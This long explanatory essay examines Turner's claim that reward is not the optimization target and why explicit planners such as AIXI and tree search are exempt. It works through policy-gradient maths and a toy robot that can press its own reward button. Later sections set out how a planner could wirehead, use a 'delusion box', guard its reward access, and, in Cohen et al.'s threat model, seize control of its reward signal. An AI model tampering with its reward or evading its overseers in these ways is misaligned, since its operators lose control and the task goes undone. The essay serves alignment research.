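# Why the argument that reward is not the optimization target exempts explicit planners

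## The argument about policy gradients, and the planners it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does instead of showing it the right answers. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training then changes the agent so that its actions bring in more reward over time. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes how an agent behaves but does not usually become the agent's goal. He thought many people in the field wrongly expected an agent trained on reward to end up wanting reward, and a clever enough one to take control of whatever dispenses it. He excluded agents that choose by searching for the action with the highest reward, and readers have disagreed ever since about how many agents that exclusion covers.

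### Reinforcement learning in outline

The reward function is a rule outside the agent that assigns a number to what happens, such as one point whenever a cleaning robot drops trash in a can. The reward signal is the number that the robot's training process receives. If a person awards the points by pressing a button, and the robot presses the button itself, the signal rises even though the rule has not changed and the floor is still dirty. Researchers call this tampering wireheading.

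An agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does, and is now usually a neural network. Many agents also have a value function, which is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state, or from taking an action in a state. It lets a chess program choose a position that wins in twenty moves, even though reaching that position gives no immediate reward. A world model is a simulator, either learned or supplied by the programmers, that predicts the results of each action.

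Model-free methods train an agent from its recorded experience without a world model. Some learn a value function and have the agent pick the action with the highest estimated value; others, called policy-gradient methods, adjust the policy directly. Model-based methods use a world model, either to plan while the agent acts or to generate extra practice during training. An agent is an explicit planner if, when it chooses an action, its program compares possible actions by their predicted consequences and takes the one that scores best. This comparison is called run-time search, and an agent can have a world model without ever doing it.

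Turner's argument concerns policy gradients, which Wu (2023) presents as a loop in a lecture at MIT. The current policy acts for a while, and the program records the states, actions and rewards, then adds up the rewards. For each action taken, it works out which small change to the network would have made that action more likely, and scales the change by the total reward. It applies these changes and starts again, so that actions from high-scoring runs become more likely. The method counts as model-free because the program doesn't need to know how the environment works. Although a changed policy will visit different states, a theorem allows the program to calculate the update by differentiating only the policy's own action probabilities, over runs that the agent really went through.

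In its plain form, the policy gradient loop never gives the policy a reward to predict or compare with another. The reward comes after the action and scales the network's update.

### What Turner argued

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, starts from this mechanism and gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain. Credit assignment, the process that identifies which earlier thoughts and decisions were responsible, then strengthens things like the thought that the pizza shop is nearby and the routine for taking out a wallet, none of which is about reward. Reward does not automatically create thoughts about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and Turner accepts that enough repetitions would produce someone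 who cares about reward for its own sake.

A few months later, in November 2022, Turner corrected his description of reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. He called that untrue in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This weakens the argument slightly, because if an update can build new computations as well as strengthen old ones, a model that starts training without reward-directed thoughts could still develop them.

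Turner's second illustration is the trash button. He renames reward the "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant overtones of the word "reward". A person presses the updater button each time a robot puts trash away. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button changes its network, and considers pressing it. Doing so would make it more inclined to press the button again. Turner asks why the robot would want that, given that no past update strengthened a decision made to get updates.

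The "reward optimizer" that Turner thinks will not arise is an agent that "not only gets lots of reward" but also "reliably makes choices like 'reward but no task completion'" over choices like "task completion but no reward". In the pizza case, such an agent would take the reward without eating the pizza rather than eat the pizza without the reward. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, and Turner adds that an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward or searching for it.

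Turner makes two claims. The first is that deep reinforcement learning agents (those built on neural networks) will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. The second is that a reward function is not a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are, but something closer to a schedule of updates. Some prominent researchers hold the opposing view. In a retrospective on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner recounts questioning Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, after a talk that in Turner's account presented trained policies as reward maximizers by default.

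That view comes partly from convergence theorems, which guarantee that certain algorithms, given enough experience, reach the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of values for all states and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world carries an enormous reward, that value eventually reaches the agent's current state, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner replies that the guarantee depends on conditions no real agent meets. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so real agents leave most things untried, including wireheading.

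Training selects for agents that score well, but these need not be agents that care about the score. Turner points to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes and produced people who mostly do not care about spreading theirs. That example shows only that selecting for an outcome can fail to produce agents that care about it. He also gives a stronger, more specific argument. Suppose that throughout training the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and that the goal is the only red object around. Selection for reward then favours agents that seek reward no more than agents that seek the goal or red things.

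"Exactly when" is a strong condition, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, challenged it in the comments. He argued that when doing the task does not earn the highest score, an agent that picks whatever it expects to earn reward will outscore one that tries to do the task, so gradient descent will favour it. Lukas Finnveden added that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thought the result less certain. He noted that reward and task usually go together in the first examples an agent meets, so it may become attached to either or both, and a small difference in score may not change this if other features of training push the other way. The disagreement is largely about how often training includes cases where doing the task does not earn the highest score, and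 Turner's argument is strongest where such cases are rare.

Turner has a further reason to expect an agent to stay attached to its task. A robot that already cares about clean floors, and understands its own training, can foresee that pressing the reward button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons while the floors stay dirty, so it leaves the button alone. Daniel Filan considered a version where the reward is human approval. Early training strengthens honest behaviour. The agent then notices that tricking its overseer would also earn approval, and avoids doing so to keep training from making it want to. Filan doubted his own story, because training in a complicated environment should also strengthen a habit of trying new things in case they earn reward. A related worry is that an agent might press the button by accident early on, and Turner suggested keeping the button out of reach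 until the agent can model the effects of pressing it. This is sensible advice, but it also shows that the conclusion depends on how the trainers arrange things.

One objection is that thoughts about reward could turn up early in training and get strengthened like any others. Turner replied in 2022 that one might as well ask why a robot that tidies a blue room does not come to care about blue walls. He qualified this reply in 2025 because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that over one reinforcement learning run, for OpenAI's o3, the model's behaviour grew more sensitive to what it believed its grader rewarded. However, the paper's measure does not distinguish wanting the grader's approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means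 to something else.

### The forerunner

Turner was building on a distinction in Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), which separated "optimised" from "optimising", and utility from reward. Training optimises a network according to reward. Whether the network is itself optimising for something, and for what, is a separate question. Mikulik wrote the essay as an informal introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a longer report that raised the concern that trained systems might pursue an objective other than the one used to train them.

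Turner acknowledged the debt in a footnote and explained where he went further. He doubts that reward should count as encoding a goal at all, and he does not expect trained agents to strongly optimize any reward signal, whether the original or a substitute. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the longer report, replied that the report's account of deceptive systems already depended on seeing reward as something that reinforces computations. Turner later reread Mikulik's essay and said it had made more of the point than he remembered.

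Richard Ngo removes much of the confusion by asking separately what the learning algorithm optimizes and what the trained policy optimizes. A policy-gradient algorithm pushes toward higher reward, but Turner's argument is about the policy it produces. This separation is harder to maintain with an explicit planner, because the program that chooses the actions is itself an optimizer.

### How the exception came to be written down

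In the 2022 essay, Turner discussed planners mainly in one short answer about AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Turner wrote that it would always kill its user and spend the rest of time wireheading unless, for example, its reward never varied. He called AIXI "explicitly a reward-maximizer" but thought it irrelevant in practice, because he knew of no real training method that produces anything close to it.

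In another answer, Turner allowed that the choice of algorithm might matter for his claim about what agents come to value, though he had considered "a few model-based setups" and thought the key lessons carried over. He also thought that reward updates the agent, rather than stating a goal, in any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates. When Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, remarked that one could build a reward maximizer directly with something like AIXI, Turner agreed that AIXI and "other hardcoded planning agents" were the known exceptions. The word "hardcoded" limits the exception to programs in which somebody wrote the search by hand and gave it reward to search for.

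Turner added the scope note on 18 September 2023, more than a year after the essay, following an argument about a language model trained on Othello moves. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had asked in what sense a tree search algorithm such as Monte Carlo tree search, or "full-blown backwards induction", does not optimize the reward. Turner replied the same day: "These algorithms do optimize the reward." He said he had meant the essay for model-free policy gradients and was dismayed to find that he had never clearly said so. The note, near the top of the essay, limits it to that setting, "including algorithms like PPO and REINFORCE".

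"These algorithms" are therefore the two that Gwern named. Backward induction starts from the ends of a game, where the rules fix the reward, and works backward, assigning each earlier position the best result that the player to move can secure. Monte Carlo tree search is for games too large for that. It simulates many continuations, spends more effort on the promising ones, and averages their results to evaluate the moves available now. In its basic form, those results are the rewards at the ends of the simulated games. Neither algorithm needs training, so there is no stage at which an agent could pick up habits that merely correlated with reward, and the central step of Turner's argument does not apply.

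Many readers took the exchange to mean that the argument fails for model-based agents generally. When Gwern later quoted the sentence to that effect, Turner objected that although the essay had analysed only the model-free case, its lesson applied more widely. In his view, a system optimizes for reward when most of its optimization power comes from "explicit search on an explicit reward criterion". AIXI works that way, and so does tree search that scores its end points by reward. Turner wrote that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, does not, which Gwern disputes. In a footnote to the version on his own website, Turner writes that he expects to draw similar conclusions about model-based algorithms but expects AIXI to be different. He suggests that the key factor is probably the fraction of computation that comes from run-time search.

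On Turner's account, the exception covers only agents whose search scores actions by reward and largely determines what they do. Having a world model is not enough to qualify. For example, the exception does not cover a robot that uses its simulator only to practise and then acts from a trained policy.

An agent can meet one of these conditions without the other. A program might search deeply but score what it finds with a learned value function. Another might compare actions by their true reward, but only the three actions that a trained policy had suggested. Turner doesn't say how to measure optimization power or how much counts as "most", so classifying such hybrids is a matter of judgement. The scope note is separate from the exception, though discussions often conflate them, and it limits what the essay argued for. Turner made his case for policy gradients and gave it up for search on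 explicit reward. He expects the same conclusion to hold for a wide range of agents in between, but has given much less argument for it.

The exception also covers some explicit planners that are not reward optimizers as Turner defines them. Backward induction on a small board game, with one point for a win, optimizes the reward in the sense of Turner's comment. But the program will never choose reward without the task over the task without reward, because winning is the only source of reward in the game it searches. AIXI fits both the exception and the definition, if Turner is right about it, since its hypotheses cover the whole environment, including whatever delivers the reward.

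### The questions to ask, in order

1. Where does reward enter the agent's choice? If it acts only through past training, the agent is on the policy-gradient side and Turner's argument applies to it directly. If the program predicts reward while acting and compares actions by the prediction, the agent is a candidate for the exception.

2. Does the predicted reward track the task or the signal? A planner whose predictions rise only when trash reaches the can has no reason to go for the button. One that predicts the number arriving at its training process does, once it understands the button.

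3. How much of the choice does the search make? Learned parts may propose the actions to consider, or score the positions where the search stops. The more they settle, the more the agent's training matters, and Turner's argument with it.

4. If the written program contains no search, could training have produced one inside the network? "Model-free" describes the training method. It does not settle what the trained network computes.

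5. Does the agent behave as the verdict predicts? Change what earns reward in one place, and see whether the agent acts differently elsewhere before it has had any new trial and error there.

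## First step: find where reward enters the agent's choice

You can tell whether reward affects an agent's choice only through past training, or also through a prediction made at the moment of choice, by checking which numbers the agent's code compares when it acts.

### How a policy gradient uses reward

Let θ stand for the network's weights and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. A run, τ, is a sequence of states and actions, and R(τ) is the total reward it earned. Training tries to raise J(θ), the average reward of the policy's runs. This is each possible run's probability times its reward, added up over all runs:

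J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

Changing the weights alters how likely each run is, but not how much reward a given run earns. The gradient ∇J, the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest, is therefore Σ ∇p(τ) R(τ). Nobody can list every possible run, so the derivation uses a rule of calculus, ∇p = p ∇log p, to turn the sum into an average (written E) over runs that the policy really produces:

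∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ) ]

The probability of a run is a product of the chance of its starting state, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each state that follows. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) goes through the terms and finds that the starting state and the environment drop out, because neither depends on the weights. Only the policy's own probabilities remain:

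∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates this average from sampled runs and moves the weights by a small step α:

θ ← θ + α R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Reward appears in the expression once, as a multiplier, and the rest depends only on the policy and on what the agent did. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the update makes actions that lead to high returns more probable and actions that lead to low returns less probable. In this plain version, the lowering is indirect. If all rewards are positive, the update pushes up the probability of every action taken, and the actions with small pushes become less probable because the probabilities must add up to one.

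Once training is over, the update line never runs again, so R(τ) is no longer used. The agent feeds its observation into the network, gets a probability for each action, and samples an action from those probabilities. Many policy-gradient programs, including PPO, also train a value function to judge whether a run went better than expected, but they use it only in the training step.

### How a planner uses reward

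An explicit planner in its purest form has a world model f, which predicts the next state, and a reward model r̂, which predicts the reward for an action in a state. At each decision it looks H steps ahead and solves this problem:

choose a₁, …, a_H to maximise r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H), where each next state is f(previous state, action)

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses model predictive control as its representative example. A model predictive controller carries out the first action of the best sequence it finds, observes the result, and solves the problem again.

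There are usually too many action sequences to try them all. The cross-entropy method draws a batch at random, keeps the sequences whose predicted reward is above a threshold, and draws the next batch from near those. Path-integral control keeps every sequence but weights it by the exponential of its predicted reward. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge et al., 2020) treats the two as one procedure with different rules for turning predicted reward into a preference. In both methods, predicted reward determines how much each sequence influences the agent's choice.

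The predicted reward is thus a cause of the action. If someone replaces r̂ with a different function and changes nothing else, the planner may act differently at its next decision. The same change can't be made to a trained policy, because it has no r̂. Neither agent needs the reward signal while it acts, but the planner has a prediction of that signal built into it.

### A robot with two options

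Suppose a robot can bin a piece of trash, for a reward of 1, or press its own reward button, for a reward of 10. Each run is a single action. The policy keeps a score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The robot currently presses the button with probability 0.001, so its expected reward is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.009.

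For a softmax, the expected gradient on an action's score is the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the expected reward. The expression appears in the proofs of *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). For the button it gives 0.001 × (10 − 1.009), or about 0.009. So training does push toward the button on average, but weakly, and almost all of the push comes from the rare occasions when the robot presses it:

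| What the robot did | Probability | Push on the button's score |
|---|---|---|
| Binned the trash | 0.999 | 1 × (0 − 0.001) = −0.001 |
| Pressed the button | 0.001 | 10 × (1 − 0.001) = 9.99 |
| Average | | about 0.009 |

With a step size of 0.1, a single press raises the probability of pressing from 0.001 to about 0.007, and after about four presses the robot presses more than half the time. But the robot has roughly a 40% chance of never pressing in its first thousand decisions, in which case the probability drifts down to about 0.0008.

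If the probability of pressing the button is zero, the gradient is zero too, even if the reward for pressing it is a million. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, but locking the button in a cupboard has the same effect. In practice, so does a probability of one in a billion if the robot will make only a million decisions, because it will almost certainly never press the button.

The convergence theorems that Turner discusses also depend on this probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that after t exact gradient updates, the policy's expected reward is within 5/(t × c²) of the best possible. Here c is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. If c is 0.001, the bound is five million divided by t. A real run may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the bound guarantees nothing when c is zero.

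How long a rare action takes to spread also depends on the update rule. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes how ordinary softmax policy gradients can be exponentially slow to leave a policy that has settled on a second-best action. When even worse actions remain, making them less likely strengthens the current favourite, which can at first make the best action less likely too. Mei and Osband's alternative scales each update by how much the action exceeded expectations and how surprising it was. For simple repeated choices, they proved that the escape time then grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. A robot trained this way would learn to press the button much sooner after its first few presses, so some of the safety that comes from button-pressing being rare depends on the algorithm.

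A planner facing the same two options chooses the one with the higher predicted reward. If its reward model predicts 1 for the trash and 10 for the button, it presses the button at its first decision, even if it has never pressed it before. If the model instead predicts 0.5 for the button, the planner throws away the trash, although pressing the button would actually give a reward of 10. The choice therefore depends on what the reward model has learned to track.

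The arithmetic for the policy assumes a separate score for each action. In a real network the actions share weights, so training on one action can change the scores of others. A robot that earns reward by stepping on the pedal of a trash can might become more likely to press buttons it has never touched. The zero gradient is therefore exact only when each action has its own score.

### The premises that fail for a planner

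Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* depends on three premises, and the pure planner violates each in a different way.

One premise of the argument is that the agent does not use reward to choose its actions. This is true of the trained policy but false of the planner, which is built to do so.

Training also gives credit only to behaviour that occurred, so a policy that has never pressed the button has had no chance to learn to press it. The strength of this protection depends on what the policy already does when training begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer pattern, in which the strategies a model explores first can determine its final solution. *Physics of RL* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that sometimes think about how they are graded. In its simulations, even a small initial tendency to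 reason about reward can become dominant if the training tasks are diverse enough. That result assumes that such reasoning helps on average and carries over from task to task at least as well as ordinary skill does, and the post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic.

The credit premise may still describe how the planner's models learned, but it no longer constrains what the planner does. A single prediction of high reward is enough for the planner to choose an action it has never taken. A policy has to press the button by chance before training can strengthen the habit of pressing it, whereas a planner might predict the reward after watching a person press it.

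The last premise is that an agent will avoid having its existing goals changed. Turner's robot cares about clean floors, foresees that pressing the button would change what it cares about, and so doesn't press it. A pure planner cares about clean floors only through its reward model. If that model assigns 10 to pressing the button, the planner counts becoming a robot that presses buttons in the plan's favour, because such a robot collects more predicted reward. The foresight that keeps Turner's robot from pressing the button would lead this planner to guard its access to it. But if the reward model gives points only for clean floors, the planner rejects the button for much the same reason as Turner's robot does. This premise therefore fails only for some planners, while the first fails for all of them.

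### Direct and amortised optimisation

The researcher Beren Millidge gave names to these two ways of choosing in December 2022, in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at an AI safety company. A direct optimiser works out its answer afresh for each new situation. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from situations to answers, using past solutions, and then relies on the mapping to generalise. "Amortised" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over time, and here a single expensive period of training pays for many cheap decisions. A commenter on the essay suggested a simpler notation, which in terms of reward comes to this:

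- Direct: action = the a that maximises r̂(s, a), solved again in every state s.
- Amortised: action = g(s), where training has already chosen g to earn high reward on average.

Both lines contain a maximisation, but in the second it is finished before the agent acts. Millidge concludes that amortised agents repeat and generalise behaviour that earned reward in the past, while for direct optimisers "reward is very much the optimization target". This distinction covers both Turner's argument and the exception he concedes, and it gives a reason for the exception.

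Language models allow a clean comparison because developers can use the same reward model in either way. They can train the language model with it and then stop using it. Or they can leave the language model unchanged, have it write many answers to each question and return the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n. One reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) classes best-of-n as optimising for reward because it searches for the highest-scoring answer. The search is very short and uses no world model or look-ahead, but reward does enter the choice. Another commenter on the Conjecture essay pointed to experiments in which performance worsened along differently shaped curves when the two methods were pushed hard against an imperfect reward model.

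Millidge also expects the two kinds of agent to behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Given more computing time, a direct optimiser can search further and arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before. An amortised one can only extend what it learned, so Millidge expects its behaviour to stay near its training data and thinks it likely to be safer. A commenter doubted this because more computing power in reinforcement learning mostly provides more experience, and if that experience includes the unwanted solutions, an amortised agent will learn them too. The robot example supports both views. A policy that never visits the button is safe from it, but one that presses it once in a thousand decisions probably won't stay at that rate for long.

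The main objection to dividing agents into direct and amortised optimisers is that most real agents fall somewhere between the two. DragonGod, in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), recommends treating them as the ends of a spectrum. Marino, Piche and colleagues built something close to a midpoint in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2021), where a trained network refines its choice of action over several steps instead of producing it in one. Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* (2026) similarly distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour selected by a process such as training, and warns that the distinction is "not a perfect binary". Millidge also acknowledges mixed cases, writing that most planners in use start from a learned policy or stop their search early and rely on a learned estimate of value.

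The objection is right about whole agents, but it weakens the first step less than it seems to. We can usually give a yes-or-no answer to whether any part of the program compares actions by predicted reward. How much that comparison affects the agent's choice is a matter of degree and needs a separate judgement.

A reader of DragonGod's post asked how a direct optimiser differs from a language model set to produce its likeliest next word, since the model also picks the option with the highest number. The difference is what the number means. The planner's 1 and 10 are forecasts, and experience can show them to be wrong. The robot's softmax scores reflect how strongly training has favoured each action and aren't forecasts of anything. They might be 7 for the trash and 0 for the button, or 107 and 100, and the robot would behave in exactly the same way. An agent that picks the action with the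 highest learned value is harder to place, because its numbers are forecasts of reward but it doesn't work out the consequences of each action when it chooses.

### AIXI as the limiting case

AIXI is a planner with no learned habits and no limit on computation. Marcus Hutter devised it, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out the framework. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, both of which can depend on everything that has happened so far.

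AIXI considers every computer program that would have produced its history of observations and rewards, and treats each as a hypothesis about the environment. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simple explanations dominate. The score of a plan is then:

score = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward that q predicts if the agent follows the plan)

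The sum runs over all programs that fit the history. AIXI takes the first action of the best-scoring plan, and a plan may make later actions depend on what the agent sees along the way. This is the same rule the planner uses, but with all computable worlds in place of a single learned world model. Reward is part of what the environment sends, so each program predicts it along with everything else, and AIXI has no separate reward model. If the evidence suggests that pressing a button raises the reward, plans that include pressing it score well.

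Turner sets AIXI aside because no known training method leads to it. Millidge later argued that AIXI and Monte Carlo tree search both maximise reward directly, and that future systems will combine such search with learned heuristics. Turner answered that AIXI would be a bad use of computing power, even in its computable approximation, and that direct optimisation had not worked at scale. The Conjecture essay supports part of this, reporting that planning does well in board games but struggles where there are many possible actions, a lot of chance or much that the agent cannot see. In the comments, Millidge added that small prediction errors compound quickly, so practical planners have to keep replanning. Millidge guessed that advanced AI would be a hybrid that relies mostly on amortised learning.

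Turner's prediction that AIXI would kill its user and wirehead depends on unlimited search over every possible world. No robot can do that, which is a good reason not to expect such extreme behaviour from real agents. But real planners still fall under the exception. A robot that looks five steps ahead with a poor world model is much worse than AIXI at finding action sequences with high reward, yet it still picks the one with the highest predicted reward, and that was enough to make it press the button in the example.

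### Why the label "model-based" misleads

The term "model-based" doesn't specify what an agent does with its world model, so it isn't enough to establish where reward enters the agent's choice. DragonGod's post nonetheless lists model-based reinforcement learning as an example of direct optimisation. The Conjecture essay comes close to doing the same, though it says only that model-based methods "typically" plan.

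*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) calls the two uses of a model decision-time planning, where the agent uses the model to choose its next action, and background planning, where the model only helps to improve the agent's policy or value function. The software toolbox *Bellman* (2021) sorts all existing model-based algorithms into these two groups, and its background planners run model-free algorithms on simulated experience. An agent in the second group can therefore be called "model-based" even if its policy chooses actions without using predicted rewards. Performance doesn't reveal which group an agent belongs to either. Alver and Precup found that background planning did better in the classical versions of the two approaches, but that modern decision-time planners could match or beat it.

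The label "policy gradient" can mislead in the opposite direction. Millidge and colleagues distinguish whether a program solves each case afresh from whether it produces a policy or a whole sequence of actions. A program could, before each action, simulate runs from its current state and use them for policy-gradient updates until it settled on what to do. It would use the REINFORCE formula, but it would belong with the planners because predicted reward would be shaping the action it was about to take. Conversely, a network could learn to output a ten-step plan in one go. Its output would look like planning, but the network would not have compared that plan with any other.

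The label "model-free" is also unreliable, since *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a model-free agent that had learned to plan inside its network.

Some agents use two rewards in different places. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* considers planners with limited abilities, such as those that can look only a few steps ahead, and finds that they often do better when they plan with a reward function other than the one their designers care about. Its algorithm uses a policy gradient to adjust the planner's internal reward so that the resulting behaviour earns more of the designers' reward. At every decision, the planner searches for actions that lead to high internal reward, so the exception for explicit planners covers the internal reward. The designers' reward only scales the updates, as in REINFORCE, and the planner never uses it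 to choose an action.

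## Second step: ask whether the predicted reward tracks the task or the signal

Whether a planner presses its own reward button depends on what its reward model has learned to predict, and its past data often don't determine this.

### Two reward models that fit the same data

Suppose a person has watched the robot for a month and pressed its button once each time it put a piece of trash in the can. The robot has never touched the button. Its records show a reward of 1 for each piece of trash binned and 0 for everything else. At least two reward models fit these records perfectly. The task model predicts 1 for each piece of trash that reaches the can. The signal model predicts the number that arrives at the robot's training process, so it predicts 1 for each button press, no matter who makes it.

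Now the person leaves the button within reach. The robot could press it ten times in the time it takes to bin one piece of trash.

| Plan | Task model predicts | Signal model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bin the trash while the person watches | 1 | 1 |
| Press the button ten times, bin nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Bin the trash while the button is unplugged | 1 | 0 |

The robot's search program bins the trash when it uses the task model and presses the button when it uses the signal model. Both planners maximise predicted reward, but only the one with the signal model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because it would rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward. The bottom two rows of the table show this choice.

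The reward model is a separate part of the program, so an evaluator can often give it situations like those two rows and read its predictions. The result applies only to the current model, since further training may change it.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the two planners as formulas for a single decision. Here s is the state that action a leads to, r is the reward received there, and u(s) is how good the state is by the standard of the task:

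- Signal planner: score(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r
- Task planner: score(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(s)

The received reward does not appear in the task planner's score, so rigging that reward doesn't raise the score. But somebody has to write u by hand, which is hard for a vague goal such as making people happy, and harder still if the agent represents states in a neural network that its designers can't read.

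### Planners built to maximise the signal

The best-known argument that planners will tamper with their reward signal concerns agents defined to maximise that signal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine an agent modelled on AIXI with access to a "delusion box", a program between the world and the agent's inputs that can rewrite anything passing through, including the reward. The agent writes this program as part of each action. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that maximises received reward will set the box to output a reward of 1 forever.

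How sure must the agent be that the box exists? Let P be that probability and r̄ the average reward it expects in a world with a box that it leaves alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes full reward in every world that has no box. Using the box is therefore certain to look better once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 without the box will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure, and an agent that expects 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure. Their result describes a signal planner that knows about the button, but it doesn't show that a planner learning its reward model from data would end up with the signal model.

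Their agent with a fixed goal also uses the box, because they define its goal in terms of what it observes, and fake observations satisfy that goal as well as real ones. The trash robot could have the same problem if its task model judged from camera images. A photograph of a full can, held in front of the lens, would score as well as a full can. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard responds by defining the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its inputs. That requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that agents without one have simpler problems. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself.

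In code, the difference can be very small. *AIXIjs* (2017) is a browser demonstration of agents based on AIXI, which plan by Monte Carlo tree search. A function called "utility" scores the simulated futures, and for the ordinary agents it reads the reward out of each predicted input, which makes them signal planners. Replacing that function turns the same program into an agent that seeks information. One of the demonstrations has a tile that sets the reward signal to about 10¹⁶, so an ordinary agent has a strong incentive to reach it once its world model includes the tile.

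Everitt and Hutter ran a small experiment of this sort. Their world had 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four ways of treating the reward: leaving it unchanged, reversing its sign, replacing it with −3, or replacing it with 3. The signal planner always chose a state with a reported reward of 3. This was almost inevitable, because it could move to any state and its beliefs already included how each distortion worked.

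More surprisingly, Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent gives every action the same score as a signal planner does if it cares about the task but is unsure what the task is and treats reward as evidence about it. For example, a chess program might think it two-thirds likely that losing is worth −1 and one-third likely that losing is worth +1, with a neutral result worth 0 either way. It could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. Reading a 1 after a loss would convince it that losing was good, so it would score this plan at 1, above the neutral result. To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow only actions after which the agent's expected reward matches the value it expects from the task. With that restriction, the agent in the 20-state world mostly kept to states that did not alter the reward.

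### Why a capable planner might adopt the signal model

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, addresses the missing step, from past data to the signal model. A short version in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, starts from a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. An agent that considers both explanations can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper. From then on the agent maximises the number the camera sees, and it always has a reason to spend more energy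 protecting the camera.

Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions one by one in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its surroundings, including where reward comes from. Cohen's example is an agent that plays each of a series of new video games fifty times, and has to work out early what earns points. The assumption can fail in narrow jobs, where trained habits are enough.

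2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of finding something out, and acts accordingly. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that breaks this assumption, and thinks that agents trained to stay close to human behaviour might break it too. So does a simple planner that treats its one reward model as certain.

3. The agent has no strong bias against the signal model. A chess program probably has one, because a world that consists of a chessboard takes far less to specify than a world with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records wins. Cohen expects the bias to be weak in agents that do economically useful work, since they have to model computers and cameras anyway.

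4. Testing is possible and costs little according to both hypotheses. This fails if the agent cares only about its next few rewards, if none of its actions would separate the hypotheses, or if it has stopped learning.

5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. Cohen has proposed sealing an agent and its human operator in together for the length of a task, with tripwires that end the session, so that such an argument might exist.

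6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one at any game it is possible to win. Cohen makes no claim about agents that are only as clever as Einstein.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to the signal model, and the other two concern whether it could then seize control of the signal. Only the first four matter for deciding whether a planner is a reward optimizer, and Cohen does not treat them as certain. Cohen's essay makes deliberately optimistic estimates, giving a 25% chance that the bias against the signal model is large in at least 35% of very advanced agents whose makers take no precautions, and a 30% chance that tests are too costly for at least 30% of such agents.

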